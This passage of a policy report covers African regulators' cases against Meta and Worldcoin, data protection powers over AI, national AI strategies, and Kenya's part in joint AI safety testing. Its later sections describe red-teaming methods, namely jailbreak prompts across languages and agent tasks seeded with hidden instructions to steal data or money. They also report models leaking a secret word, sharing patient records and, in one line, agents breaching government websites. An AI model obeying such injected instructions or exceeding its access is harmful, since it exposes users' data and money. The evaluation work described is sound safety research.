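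Meta asked the Federal High Court to suspend the orders. The judge refused, so Meta sued to overturn them, arguing that the commission had denied it a fair hearing. Meta also threatened to shut down its Nigerian operations. In October 2025, on the day the court was due to rule, the two sides announced that they would settle.

They did not publish the terms. Premium Times later obtained certified copies, and allAfrica republished its report as *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026). Under the terms, the NDPC cancelled the $32.8 million payment and all its orders, and agreed not to reopen the same matters. Meta admitted nothing, promised its "best endeavours" to improve data protection, and paid the commission's lawyers. These terms contradict PPC Land's report that Meta had settled "for $32.8 million".

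Meta also agreed to support a two-year programme of public awareness, research and training for data protection staff. When the NDPC launched the programme in June 2026, it insisted that its legal powers were intact, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). The arrangement is still awkward, because a regulator that relies on a company's support for its programmes has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

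The NDPC's spokesperson defended the settlement by saying the commission wanted "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses". Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times that the law already required most of what Meta had promised, and that there was no strong evidence that Meta had changed how it treated Nigerians' data. Tracy Keshi of the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development thought the settlement weakened the NDPC, but saw some value in the regulator's ability to get a large platform to negotiate at all.

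### How the total reached $290 million

Nigeria's advertising regulator, ARCON, imposed a third penalty, of ₦60 billion, on Meta's local subsidiary, Facebook Nigeria Operations Limited. A federal judge struck it down in June 2026. Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* (2026) reports that the regulator had exceeded its legal powers and denied the company a fair hearing. A foreign company thus escaped a penalty despite having a local subsidiary, because the regulator had not followed the law.

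The widely reported $290 million is the sum of the three penalties. MFWA's article describes it as a single fine that the tribunal upheld, but the tribunal upheld only $220 million.

| Agency | Legal basis | Penalty | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCCPC | Competition and consumer protection law | $220 million | Tribunal upheld it in April 2025; Meta was negotiating a settlement in September 2026 |
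| NDPC | Data protection act | $32.8 million | The NDPC gave it up in October 2025 |
| ARCON | Advertising law | ₦60 billion, or about $37 million | A court struck it down in June 2026 |

Meta is not known to have paid any of these penalties. Whether it returned to the 2016 data-sharing rules is also unclear.

### What competition and consumer law added

The only penalty that still stands came from the competition and consumer commission. Its powers predated the data protection act, so it could begin its case while data protection in Nigeria still rested on contested rules. Meta argued that privacy was outside the commission's remit, but the tribunal held that the commission could protect consumers and competition even in sectors with their own regulators.

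Data protection law concerns whether Meta had a valid reason to use someone's data. Under competition law, the commission could also argue that Meta was abusing a dominant position by imposing terms that users had little choice but to accept. The comparison with Europe helped because Meta already gave Europeans more control and could hardly claim that doing so was impossible.

ARTICLE 19 (2024), which campaigns for freedom of expression, considered the commission's orders about Meta's conduct highly significant, particularly the order for a screen where users could choose whether to share additional data. It noted that a company of Meta's size might treat the $220 million penalty as a cost of doing business in Nigeria.

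But differences between the two commissions' laws may not fully explain their different results. The NDPC's act also allows large fines, but the NDPC abandoned its orders before a judge had ruled on them, whereas the competition commission defended its order through an appeal. The competition commission may now compromise too, and the value of its victory will depend on how much of the order remains in force.

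Private litigants have since won a finding similar to the one the NDPC gave up. In January 2026, a Nigerian non-profit organisation and five Facebook and Instagram users sued Meta in Lagos. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* that the High Court ruled in September that Meta had profiled the users for advertising without a lawful basis. The court awarded the plaintiffs $100,000 of the $200 million they had sought and gave Meta until 20 November to show in a sworn statement that its Nigerian operations complied with the law. Meta can appeal.

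The same month, another Nigerian court dismissed a $25 million privacy claim against Meta because the applicant had too little evidence (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*). A private claimant can sue when a regulator won't act, but a regulator is more likely to obtain the company's internal documents.

### Kenya and the eye scans

Worldcoin offered Kenyans cryptocurrency worth about KSh 7,000 ($50) to let a device called the Orb scan their irises. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, had companies in the United States and Germany, and two related companies were in the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands. A Kenyan company, Platinum De Plus, helped carry out the scans.

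Kenya's data protection office discovered the scanning in March 2022, and in June it told Tools for Humanity to restrict it. That September the companies' lawyers replied by email that their clients would continue despite the instruction, according to the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). The office still registered two of the companies as handlers of personal data and did not cancel their certificates until September 2023.

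Thousands of people queued at a Nairobi conference centre to have their eyes scanned for Worldcoin, and within days the government halted the scans over security concerns. The data protection office then found that people's consent was invalid and the transfer of their data abroad unlawful, as JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations* (2023) reports. The data was on Amazon servers in South Africa, according to CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

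In June 2024 Tools for Humanity announced that it would resume operations after Kenya's chief prosecutor closed his case, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*. But a High Court case that five civil society organisations, led by the Katiba Institute and including the Law Society of Kenya, had filed in August 2023 was still open.

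The companies argued that these organisations should have complained to the data protection office first. The judge disagreed, because the law lets only the people whose data is at stake complain to the office, while Kenya's constitution lets anyone sue in the public interest. The companies also objected that nobody had served the court papers on them abroad. The judge rejected this too, because the companies had agents in Kenya and their Kenyan lawyers had taken part in the case without protest.

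In May 2025 she ordered the companies to delete the scans within seven days, under the data protection commissioner's supervision. She also barred them from collecting more scans without properly assessing the risks, or by paying people in cryptocurrency to consent. The order included no fine or damages.

The data protection office publicly confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026, after an audit, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). This was more than eight months after the order, but the data may have been deleted much sooner. The commissioner had told a parliamentary committee about the deletion months earlier, according to The Standard's *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*. The Katiba Institute praised the office for ensuring full compliance.

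The Worldcoin case is the clearest example of an African state making a foreign technology company reverse something it had done. It casts some doubt on the idea that a regulator must build capacity before it can have leverage, because Kenya's data protection office was small and young when it took on the company. But Worldcoin openly defied the office until the government halted the scans, and a court, rather than the office, ordered the deletion. Worldcoin also had a reason to comply because it wanted to return to Kenya.

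### A developer with no local office

These cases suggest four conditions for success: a market the company wants to keep, a local presence, a clear breach of the law and support from the courts. A frontier developer may have no office, staff or equipment in a country and sell only access to its model there, over the internet. Such a company would be much harder to bind than Meta or Worldcoin.

The NDPC counted more than 60 million Nigerians whose data Meta handled, which helps explain why Meta did not carry out its threat to leave. An AI developer with few paying customers in a country would lose little by blocking access from there. A developer might stay in Nigeria for its potential growth, but Lesotho or Eswatini would have almost no leverage alone. Small states could gain more by setting joint purchasing conditions. A government would also have less leverage once its own offices depend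 on the model, since losing access would hurt them too.

Local presence made the most practical difference in Kenya because officials could stop the queues and investigate the Orb, which also lacked the approval Kenya requires for communications equipment. If a company only provides remote access, officials have nothing comparable to stop or seize.

A foreign technology company's absence from a country would not always put it beyond that country's law. Of the 20 African laws that Raji and colleagues studied, 11 extend to companies abroad. Meta lost in Lagos despite pointing out that it was a Delaware company with its main office in California. A Kenyan judge wrote that courts should not insist rigidly on old procedures for delivering court papers abroad when email is faster and often more secure.

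Collecting a penalty would be harder. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines, so a developer with no assets in Nigeria could ignore a Nigerian fine if it was willing to lose its customers there. The regulator would have more power over those customers, and could tell a bank or a phone company not to build services on a model whose developer refused to answer questions. It could also try to block the product, as Côte d'Ivoire did in 2023 when it ordered the deactivation of the ride-hailing app Yango. But individual users can easily get around a block on a remote model, so a block would mainly affect businesses that obey the law.

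A clear breach is also less likely in the cases that matter most for AI safety. Worldcoin began scanning without registering, bought people's consent and defied a written instruction. An AI developer could break data protection law just as clearly, for example by misusing its customers' conversations. But a model that can help someone break into a power company's network may not break any law in the country until someone uses it that way. Even if a law forbade dangerous abilities, the regulator would need tests to prove that the model had them.

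Court support carries over best from data protection to AI, because a judge can rule against a company that has no local office. But African courts have ruled both for and against companies. A new AI regulator that exceeded its powers or acted without a hearing could lose in court, as the advertising regulator did, and might not get a second chance to establish its authority.

None of these conditions explains why the NDPC gave up. Nigeria is a large market, Meta has a subsidiary there, the commission had found a breach, and a judge had refused to suspend its orders. The commission seems to have lacked the will to continue. It cited the balance between regulation and economic growth, and Meta's threat to leave may also have influenced it. Nigeria's government has also sent mixed signals. allAfrica's *Presidential Aide's Defence of Facebook Judgment Sparks Debate* (2026) reports that in July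 2026 a presidential aide publicly defended the court ruling that freed Facebook from the advertising penalty. The same month, the president ordered a new investigation into Meta and other technology companies.

### Local products and foreign training

Nigeria and Kenya exercised power over products that people used locally, telling companies when to ask for consent, which data to stop sharing and which scans to delete. No African regulator has exercised power over how a frontier developer trains its models, which would mean having a say in what data goes into a model, which tests the developer must run before release, and whether it should stop a training run that looks dangerous.

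The NDPC came closest to making Meta examine its underlying systems when it ordered the company to assess how its algorithms affected human rights and democracy in Nigeria. The settlement replaced that order with a general promise to meet the law's requirements on assessments. Ndatse said the privacy features Nigerians see on Meta's services belong to a global system shaped by stricter rules in places such as Europe. Raji (2026), in *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa*, likewise told an audience of privacy engineers that their profession rarely considers how African countries enforce their laws.

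Nigeria's new investigation could test whether an African state can influence how AI models are trained. *Tinubu directs FCCPC to investigate Meta, Google, X, AI platforms* (Suleiman, 2026) reports that the president told the competition commission to investigate Meta, Google, X and generative AI platforms after media organisations complained that technology companies had used their content without permission. If developers trained models on Nigerian journalism, the commission might be able to make them pay for it. It could not remove the articles from a finished model on American servers, though it could try to restrict the model's sale in Nigeria. Kenya's Worldcoin order was similarly limited because it covered the scans but not any software the company might have trained on them.

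African regulators can still use their control over sales to get useful information. A country with a large market, such as Nigeria, could require developers to report serious incidents or share the results of safety tests in Hausa and Yoruba before they sell to banks and ministries. But control over sales would offer little protection from a model that the developer has not released, or one that criminals use from another country. For example, the OpenAI agents that breached Australian government websites could have done so even if OpenAI had no customers in Australia.

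Regulators can also make joint demands about design. In February 2026 the heads of data protection authorities in 61 countries called on technology companies to build safeguards against non-consensual AI-generated images into their models. Tech Hive Advisory lists Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius and Nigeria among the signatories. The statement carries no penalty, so a company that ignores it risks only what each authority can enforce in its own country.

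## How far data protection experience carries over to advanced AI

African data protection authorities can already investigate any AI system that handles personal data, even without an AI law. Dorcas Tsebee and Ridwan Oloyede reviewed 39 African data protection laws for IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Of these laws, 35 give people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it could significantly affect them, and 32 require organisations to use personal data fairly.

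These powers concern what an organisation does with people's data. Much of frontier oversight concerns what a model can do, whoever's data it contains.

| Power | Use against an AI system | What it doesn't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Make an organisation set out the risks to people's data before it launches the system | Whether the model can help someone break into a network or make a weapon |
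| Rules on automated decisions | Challenge a bank that lets software alone refuse someone a loan | Models that write, advise or act without deciding anything about a particular person |
| Breach notices | Learn that a system has leaked personal data, and whose | A dangerous ability that a developer discovers in its own tests |
| Inspections | Demand documents and logs, and visit offices in the country | Models and training computers abroad |

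Suppose a developer finds during testing that its new model can break into well-defended networks. No personal data has leaked and nobody outside the company has used the model, so the developer would not normally have to notify a data protection authority.

Judging such an ability is a different kind of work. Testers set the model tasks such as breaking into a copy of a company's network, give it the tools and computing time that a determined attacker would have, and vary their approach in case it can do more than it first shows. To judge the developer's safeguards, they try to get around the model's refusals and obtain the same help, then try again after each fix. These tests can influence the release only if they happen before it, so the developer must grant access early. An authority could ask about the tests in an impact assessment, but without testers of its own it would have to trust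 the developer's answers.

The authorities' skills also carry over unevenly. Experience with ordinary complaints would help an AI regulator handle incidents and enforce rules, but evaluation draws on machine learning, cyber security and statistics. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Shehu and Onunwa, 2025) found that few African regulators had the technical capacity to audit algorithms. Audits for discrimination are probably the best place to start, since Goyal and colleagues found that they depend less on deep access to the model.

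Hiring frontier testers would be difficult. Kenya's data protection office spends about $16,000 a year on each employee, while Britain's AISI pays up to £145,000. Training existing staff is cheaper. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Research* page lists a July 2025 AI training playbook for data protection authorities, which the centre piloted with South Africa's regulator. But its *GCG Annual Report* (2026) names Google as the centre's partner in training African authorities, which may one day have to investigate Google.

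### A leak and a fraud

Suppose a Kenyan bank runs a customer service chatbot on a frontier model rented from an American developer. A customer asks about her loan, and the chatbot shows her another person's name, identity number and debts. A week later, a fraudster uses the developer's own app, which runs on the same model, to write convincing Swahili messages that appear to come from the bank, and several people send him money.

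Kenya's data protection office could treat the leak much like any other. The bank chose to connect the chatbot to its customers' records, so it is responsible for the leak. Investigators would ask for the chatbot's logs, find out how many people's records it had exposed and check whether the bank had assessed the risks before launch. The cause might well be ordinary, such as a chatbot that could open every customer's file when it needed only one. The office could order the bank to restrict that access and compensate the man. It could then check the fix by asking the chatbot the same question again. The case would be harder if the model had memorised the data during training, because then only the developer could fix it.

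The office can do much less about the fraud. It could investigate the fraudster for misusing people's phone numbers, though finding him is a job for the police. The developer may not have misused anyone's data. The complaint against the developer is that its model should have refused the request. One transcript can't show whether it should have, because a request for a polite message from a bank looks much the same whether it comes from a bank or a fraudster.

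An evaluator would have to send the model hundreds of requests in Swahili and English, some plainly criminal and some innocent, and count how often it helped with each kind. She would compare the results with those of other models and check whether the model made the fraud any easier than a template from the internet would. Data protection law doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, so someone would have to decide on one.

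The two complaints might also be connected. If the fraudster chose his victims from the leaked records, quick action on the leak could have prevented some of the losses. Ordinary data protection work can therefore reduce the harm that criminals do with advanced AI, even when the authority can't evaluate the model.

### What authorities have done about AI

Morocco's data protection authority imposed a seven-month moratorium on facial recognition in 2019 and later extended it to the end of 2020. In 2023 Senegal's commission refused a company's application to monitor its employees with facial recognition. The Senegalese case resembles a decision on whether a developer may release a model, because the company needed approval first. But the commission was judging a use, which a regulator can often do from a written application. Judging a model may also require discovering abilities that the developer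 itself does not know about.

Such refusals are unusual. According to Tsebee and Oloyede, African authorities have mostly responded to AI with studies, guidelines and announcements, such as a 2020 guide from Mauritius on AI and health data. Courts have also begun to apply data protection law to automated systems. Tech Hive Advisory reports that in early 2026 a Nigerian court fined a bank ₦2.3 million because its automated loan recovery process used a customer's data without adequate verification.

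The joint statement on AI-generated imagery of 23 February 2026 comes closer to frontier oversight because it concerns how companies build their models. An enforcement working group of the Global Privacy Assembly, the international forum of data protection authorities, issued the statement, and at least six African authorities signed it. According to Tech Hive Advisory, it asked for safeguards within the models, meaningful transparency, and specific protection for children and vulnerable groups.

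Data protection authorities had a clear legal interest here, because a realistic fake image of an identifiable person involves that person's data. They would have a much weaker claim to demand safeguards against hacking. An authority could cheaply follow up the statement by prompting the main image generators for fake pictures of a volunteer and publishing how often they refused. The authority would then be testing a safeguard itself, which few data protection cases require.

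### National AI policy in late 2026

By April 2026, 17 African countries had adopted a national AI strategy, according to the OECD, although it also lists one of them, Lesotho, as still developing its strategy. The Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* counts about 15 adopted frameworks, with 24 more states drafting one. On either count, most of the AU's 55 members have not adopted a strategy.

| Country | Strategy | Latest known position |
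|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Adopted in 2020, updated in 2025 | Also has a national AI governance framework |
| Kenya | Adopted in 2025 | A Senate committee wants to shelve the AI Bill until there is a national policy |
| Morocco | Announced plans in early 2026 to unveil a roadmap, "Morocco AI 2030" | Not on the OECD's April list of adopted strategies |
| Nigeria | Adopted in 2025 | Relies on its data protection act; campaigners want AI legislation |
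| Rwanda | Adopted in 2022 | Has AI ethics guidelines; approved a national AI agency in June 2026 |
| South Africa | None; a policy framework dates from 2024 | A new draft policy is due before cabinet by March 2027 |

None of the six is known to have a general AI act in force, but their data protection laws provide some binding rules in the meantime. Nigeria's data protection act, for example, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and a 2025 directive adds safeguards for children's data, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress*.

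Carelessness set South Africa's AI policy back a year. The cabinet approved a draft in March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. Sixteen days later the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list contained fictitious sources. He said this was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's credibility (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the public will be able to comment on the new draft only after it has gone to cabinet. In November the officials rewriting the policy told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it, while the committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI act (TechCentral, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*, 2026).

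Kenya has slowed its AI legislation more deliberately. A Senate committee rejected the country's AI Bill in October out of concern that harsh penalties and compliance rules could stifle local innovation (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). In early December a committee recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill, arguing that legislation should wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). The government had set up a technical committee to write that policy and hoped to finish it by June.

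Waiting to pass an AI act may be sensible if the alternative is a law that nobody can enforce, but it leaves Kenya, the only African member of the international testing network, without one. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes* that a government committee has proposed a framework against these threats. Those threats are much closer to the dangers that frontier evaluators study.

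### How governments talk about risk

Iluobe and Selvan studied how African governments present AI in public. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten states and the AU between 2023 and 2026. They also analysed the AU's strategy and the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries (their introduction says 12). The documents were too few and too varied for reliable computer analysis, so Iluobe and Selvan read each one in full and coded it by hand.

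They rated the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and depth, meaning how specific a document was about implementation, monitoring and enforcement. Tone could be enthusiastic, cautious or instrumental, which means treating AI as a tool that needs management. They sorted the speeches by posture. "Development champions" mostly promote growth, "governance advocates" stress regulation and ethics, and "strategic balancers" combine the two.

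| Government | Safety in its strategy | Safety in its statements | Posture in its statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Ghana, Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
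| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire, Zambia | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Uganda | Not coded | Low | Development champion |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not coded | Not coded |

Every strategy strongly emphasized development, but six of the 13 national documents paid little attention to safety. The risks covered in the strategies were mostly what Iluobe and Selvan call "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, privacy violations, biased algorithms, cyber attacks and job losses. They found little about "structural" risks, which include the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology and the loss of human oversight over more capable systems.

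The study has several limits, some of which Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge. They included only statements mainly about AI, left some out because of language barriers, and measured what governments say rather than what they do. They don't report checking whether two readers would give the same ratings. Their scale for depth also does little to distinguish the national documents, since 12 of the 13 received the same score.

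The two kinds of risk are also hard to separate. Kenya's strategy lists data colonialism and platform power as challenges, and both look like the structural risks that Iluobe and Selvan say governments neglect. The study is still good evidence that these governments rarely discuss the most advanced systems in public, but it doesn't show that their officials couldn't work on them.

### What the 79.5 percent figure measures

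The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* compares 135 countries on their rules and whether they carry them out. Its publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance, hired a local expert in each country, and the data cover November 2023 to September 2025. African countries averaged 22 out of 100, against about 35 worldwide. Of the 39 African countries in the index, only Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco scored above the world average, according to African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026).

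Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that 79.5 percent of AI governance indicators in Africa have no legal framework. The figure appears to count combinations of a country and a topic, such as children's rights in Ghana or the environment in Zambia, so it should not be read as the share of African countries without an AI law. For these combinations, the researchers found neither a binding nor a voluntary framework. Fully binding frameworks covered 4.68 percent, which leaves about 16 percent for strategies, guidance and other weaker rules.

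The index's totals fit this interpretation. Its researchers recorded 170 cases in which a framework covered a topic, or about 4.4 per African country, and 21 percent of these frameworks were legally enforceable. If the 170 cases make up the remaining 20.5 percent, enforceable rules cover 0.21 × 20.5, or about 4.3 percent of all combinations, which is close to Le360's figure.

A low score is weak evidence about readiness for frontier oversight, because the index also covers subjects such as gender equality and workers' rights. The index does record that Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria had recently adopted new safety measures, according to Le360.

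### Whether strategies are repeating the enforcement gap

According to the OECD, Lesotho adopted an AI strategy in 2025, but it has still not appointed the commission that its 2011 data protection act requires. Other countries also find it easier to write a document than to set up an office. The Lawyers Hub scored 54 states on 80 indicators, and every African sub-region did best on strategy and worst on implementation. Reserved budgets and independent oversight bodies were very rare. The Lawyers Hub has an interest in this conclusion because it has proposed a continental fund for AI governance. However, Shehu and Onunwa likewise found that most strategies lack any system for tracking progress.

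Researchers for the global index found evidence of implementation for 66 percent of African frameworks on labour and skills, but for only 20 percent of those on ethics and sustainability. Governments may be readier to carry out skills policies because a training programme gives ministers something to announce, while an oversight body could tell them to stop using a system.

The gap is reappearing, but it is too early to say how long it will last. Nine of the 17 countries on the OECD's list adopted their first strategy in 2024 or 2025, and even Kenya's data protection office did not issue its first fine until three years after parliament passed the law. Unlike an act, a strategy usually gives citizens no rights to enforce, so a country with only a strategy has further to go than Kenya did in 2019, unless it relies on its existing data protection authority.

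Appointments and budgets would be the first sign that AI policy is taking a better course. Zimbabwe's new strategy proposes an AI act, a national AI council and an implementation office. How soon the government funds the council and the office and appoints their leaders will help show whether that is happening there. Rwanda's agency will need engineers as well as a director.

Published decisions would be better evidence. An authority could report how often it made an organisation change an automated system, and whether staff found the change still in place a year later. For advanced AI, the equivalent would be a case in which a public body tested a model's safeguards, published its findings and got the developer to fix a weakness.

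## What African testers have contributed to model evaluation

Kenya is the only African member of the international network whose institutes test AI models together, so its record is the best evidence of what an African public body can contribute to model evaluation. The network has published reports on three joint exercises. In the second, Kenyan staff marked models' answers in Swahili. In the third, they wrote new tasks that became part of the test in every language. None of the reports records Kenya running a model itself.

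African researchers outside government have gone further, writing their own safety tests for African languages and running them on recent models. Their funding is often foreign, and companies often control the models they test.

### Three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A trial of joint testing | Safeguards in ten languages; cyber security | AI agents: fraud, data leaks and hacking |
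| Models | Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both from 2024, in the language tests | Not named, so nobody outside can date them |
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Ran models | The three leaders | The three leaders and Australia | The two leaders, Australia, the EU, France and South Korea |
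| Kenya's recorded part | None | Marked answers in Swahili and analysed them | Wrote ten fraud tasks; translated, marked and analysed in Swahili; helped analyse the hacking tests |

The first exercise was a small pilot, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls a "proof-of-concept". The American institute compared the model's performance in 14 languages, and Adan and colleagues note that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. No African institution has a recorded role in that analysis. This is unsurprising, because Kenya joined the network at its launch that same week, as Jackson (2024) reports in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

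The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The institutes translated up to 699 English prompts, some harmful and some innocent, into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the prompts through both models in all ten languages. Another AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and speakers of each language checked its judgments.

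Safeguards were slightly weaker in most languages than in English. On average, people found 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm.

The Kenyan team also found faults that an average does not show. Some answers switched between Swahili and English, and others repeated the question. In one case a model refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed it. The automated judge also made mistakes, such as failing to recognise a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi..." ("Sorry, I can't..."), which any Swahili speaker would have understood.

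### Kenya's fraud tasks

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fraud and data-leak tests worked. The agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, so nothing it did could affect real people. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden instruction to steal data or money, and the agent had to ignore that instruction. A third kind was innocent but risky to carry out, such as sending a document when two contacts had the same name.

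The institutes adapted most of the 156 tasks from public benchmarks, but the Kenyan team wrote ten new ones. These covered frauds such as phishing and impersonation, and the team also wrote the simulated tools an agent would need to carry them out. Kenya's tasks made up only 6 percent of the total and about one in eight of the fraud tasks.

Still, Kenya's tasks changed what the network tested. Institutes in France, Japan and South Korea graded how agents responded to fraud scenarios that Kenyans had written. This is good evidence against the claim that a state with few staff can take part only symbolically. However, Seah and colleagues break down their main results by language, type of risk and type of task, but not by who wrote the task, so the results don't show whether Kenya's tasks exposed failures that the others missed.

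In Swahili, the larger model passed 51 percent of the tasks and the smaller one 20 percent. Their averages across all languages were about 46 and 23 percent, so neither model was unusually unsafe in Swahili. Both did worst on openly malicious requests for private information. The larger model refused about a fifth of these 29 requests and the smaller one refused none. The Kenyan team also found that the larger model would share patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking or whether the patients had agreed.

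These figures are rough because they come from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. An agent could also fail a harmless task through incompetence, for example because it could not use a tool.

In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two sets of security puzzles. Kenya, Canada and South Korea joined them in analysing the results, including why the models failed. On the harder set, one model used up its text allowance in 81 percent of its failed attempts. Doubling the allowance barely improved the success rate, so the model was probably wasting its effort rather than running short of text. This kind of analysis is useful practice for evaluators, and Kenyan staff could get some of it without running the models.

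Kenya's role grew between the second and third joint exercises. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise that the network had published by October 2026, so Kenya has had no public opportunity to expand its role since.

### What is known about Kenya's institute

The exercise reports credit "Kenya AISI" with the Swahili chapters but do not describe its legal basis, host or budget. According to Adan and colleagues, the institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own. They estimate that four Kenyans contributed to each of the two exercises. The same four people appear to be listed in both reports, which suggests a stable but very small team.

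It is unclear whether these four are civil servants or researchers borrowed from elsewhere. This matters for the view that taking part early builds capacity, because a government keeps borrowed researchers only as long as their employers agree. The president's technology envoy represented Kenya at the network's launch, but that doesn't show which part of government is responsible for the institute.

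Kenya has no dedicated AI law in force, according to Chambers and Partners' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), so the institute cannot use one as its legal basis. The AI Bill, which a Senate committee wants to shelve, would create an AI commissioner. CIPIT's *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem* reports that the commissioner's office could demand records, issue enforcement notices and impose fines. Without such a law, Kenyan evaluators who wanted to test a closed model in depth would probably depend on the developer's consent, as Britain's do.

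### The comparison with Canada

Canada is the only other member with no recorded model runs in any of the three exercises. Its staff translated prompts into Cantonese and Farsi, marked the answers, wrote the analyses for both languages and helped with the hacking tests. They also noticed problems that people without local knowledge would have missed. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but the request was legal in Canada because the copyright had expired there in 2016.

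Adan and colleagues conclude from this comparison that national income alone does not explain who runs the models. That is correct, since Canada is rich and has not run one. But the network's other eight rich members have each run a model in at least one exercise, and Kenya, the only member that isn't rich, has not. Canada's case therefore doesn't rule out that Kenya would have run models if it had had more money.

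The two countries may also have had different reasons. Canada could presumably have paid for the computing, so it may have chosen to specialise in languages. Kenya may have made the same choice, or it may have lacked suitable computers. As Adan and colleagues acknowledge, readers cannot tell from published reports whether a country chose its role or had no alternative. A report can also omit work that a member did.

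Kenya contributed more to the design of the tests than Canada did. In the third exercise, four institutes outside the leadership, those of Australia, France, South Korea and Kenya, made substantial additions to the design, such as tasks, measures or variations on the main test. Of the four, only Kenya has no record of running a model. A shortage of ideas is therefore unlikely to explain Kenya's limited role.

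### Where the automated judges failed

Paying people to read thousands of answers is expensive, so evaluators increasingly have one AI model mark another's work. In the July 2025 exercise, the larger of two judge models disagreed with human markers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and in Swahili the judges disagreed with the Kenyan markers on about 40 percent of tasks on average.

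The judges usually erred by being too lenient. When one task told an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, they classified the request as harmless. Relying on them alone would have made the agents look safer than they were.

Swahili alone does not fully explain why the judges disagreed with people. In the February 2025 exercise, disagreement exceeded 5 percent in six languages, and Swahili was not one of them. The highest rate was 18.9 percent, in Japanese. The July tasks were harder to mark because a judge had to follow a series of actions. The smaller agent also gave confusing answers in Swahili, often switching to English or asking for more information when it should have refused. On data-leak tasks, the judges disagreed with people on about 35 percent of the larger agent's answers and 53 percent of the smaller one's.

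The choice of judge may have made things worse. The exercise used the smaller judge model to mark nine languages, although the model's developer says it supports only English. The Kenyan markers were well placed to detect its mistakes in Swahili, but the leaders were responsible for the scoring. It would be better to let each institute test a judge in its own language first and reject it if it made too many mistakes.

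### Refusals in four West African languages

Swahili is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, where people use it for schooling, banking and health care. Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo each have tens of millions of speakers. Weak safeguards in these languages would therefore affect many people, and would also let anyone with a translation tool get around the English safeguards.

Godwin Faruna, a researcher at Fagmart Lab, built a test of such safeguards for four languages spoken in Nigeria (*LSR*, 2026). In January 2026, Faruna gave 14 harmful requests in each language to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The requests concerned physical harm, poisons and targeted violence, and some were made under the pretext of history or culture.

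Faruna defines lost safety as 1 − R(L)/R(English), where R(L) is the share of requests the model refuses in language L. A score of 0 means the model refuses as often in L as in English, and a score of 1 means it never refuses in L. But the published scores are the English refusal rate minus the rate in the other language. The last column below uses the stated formula.

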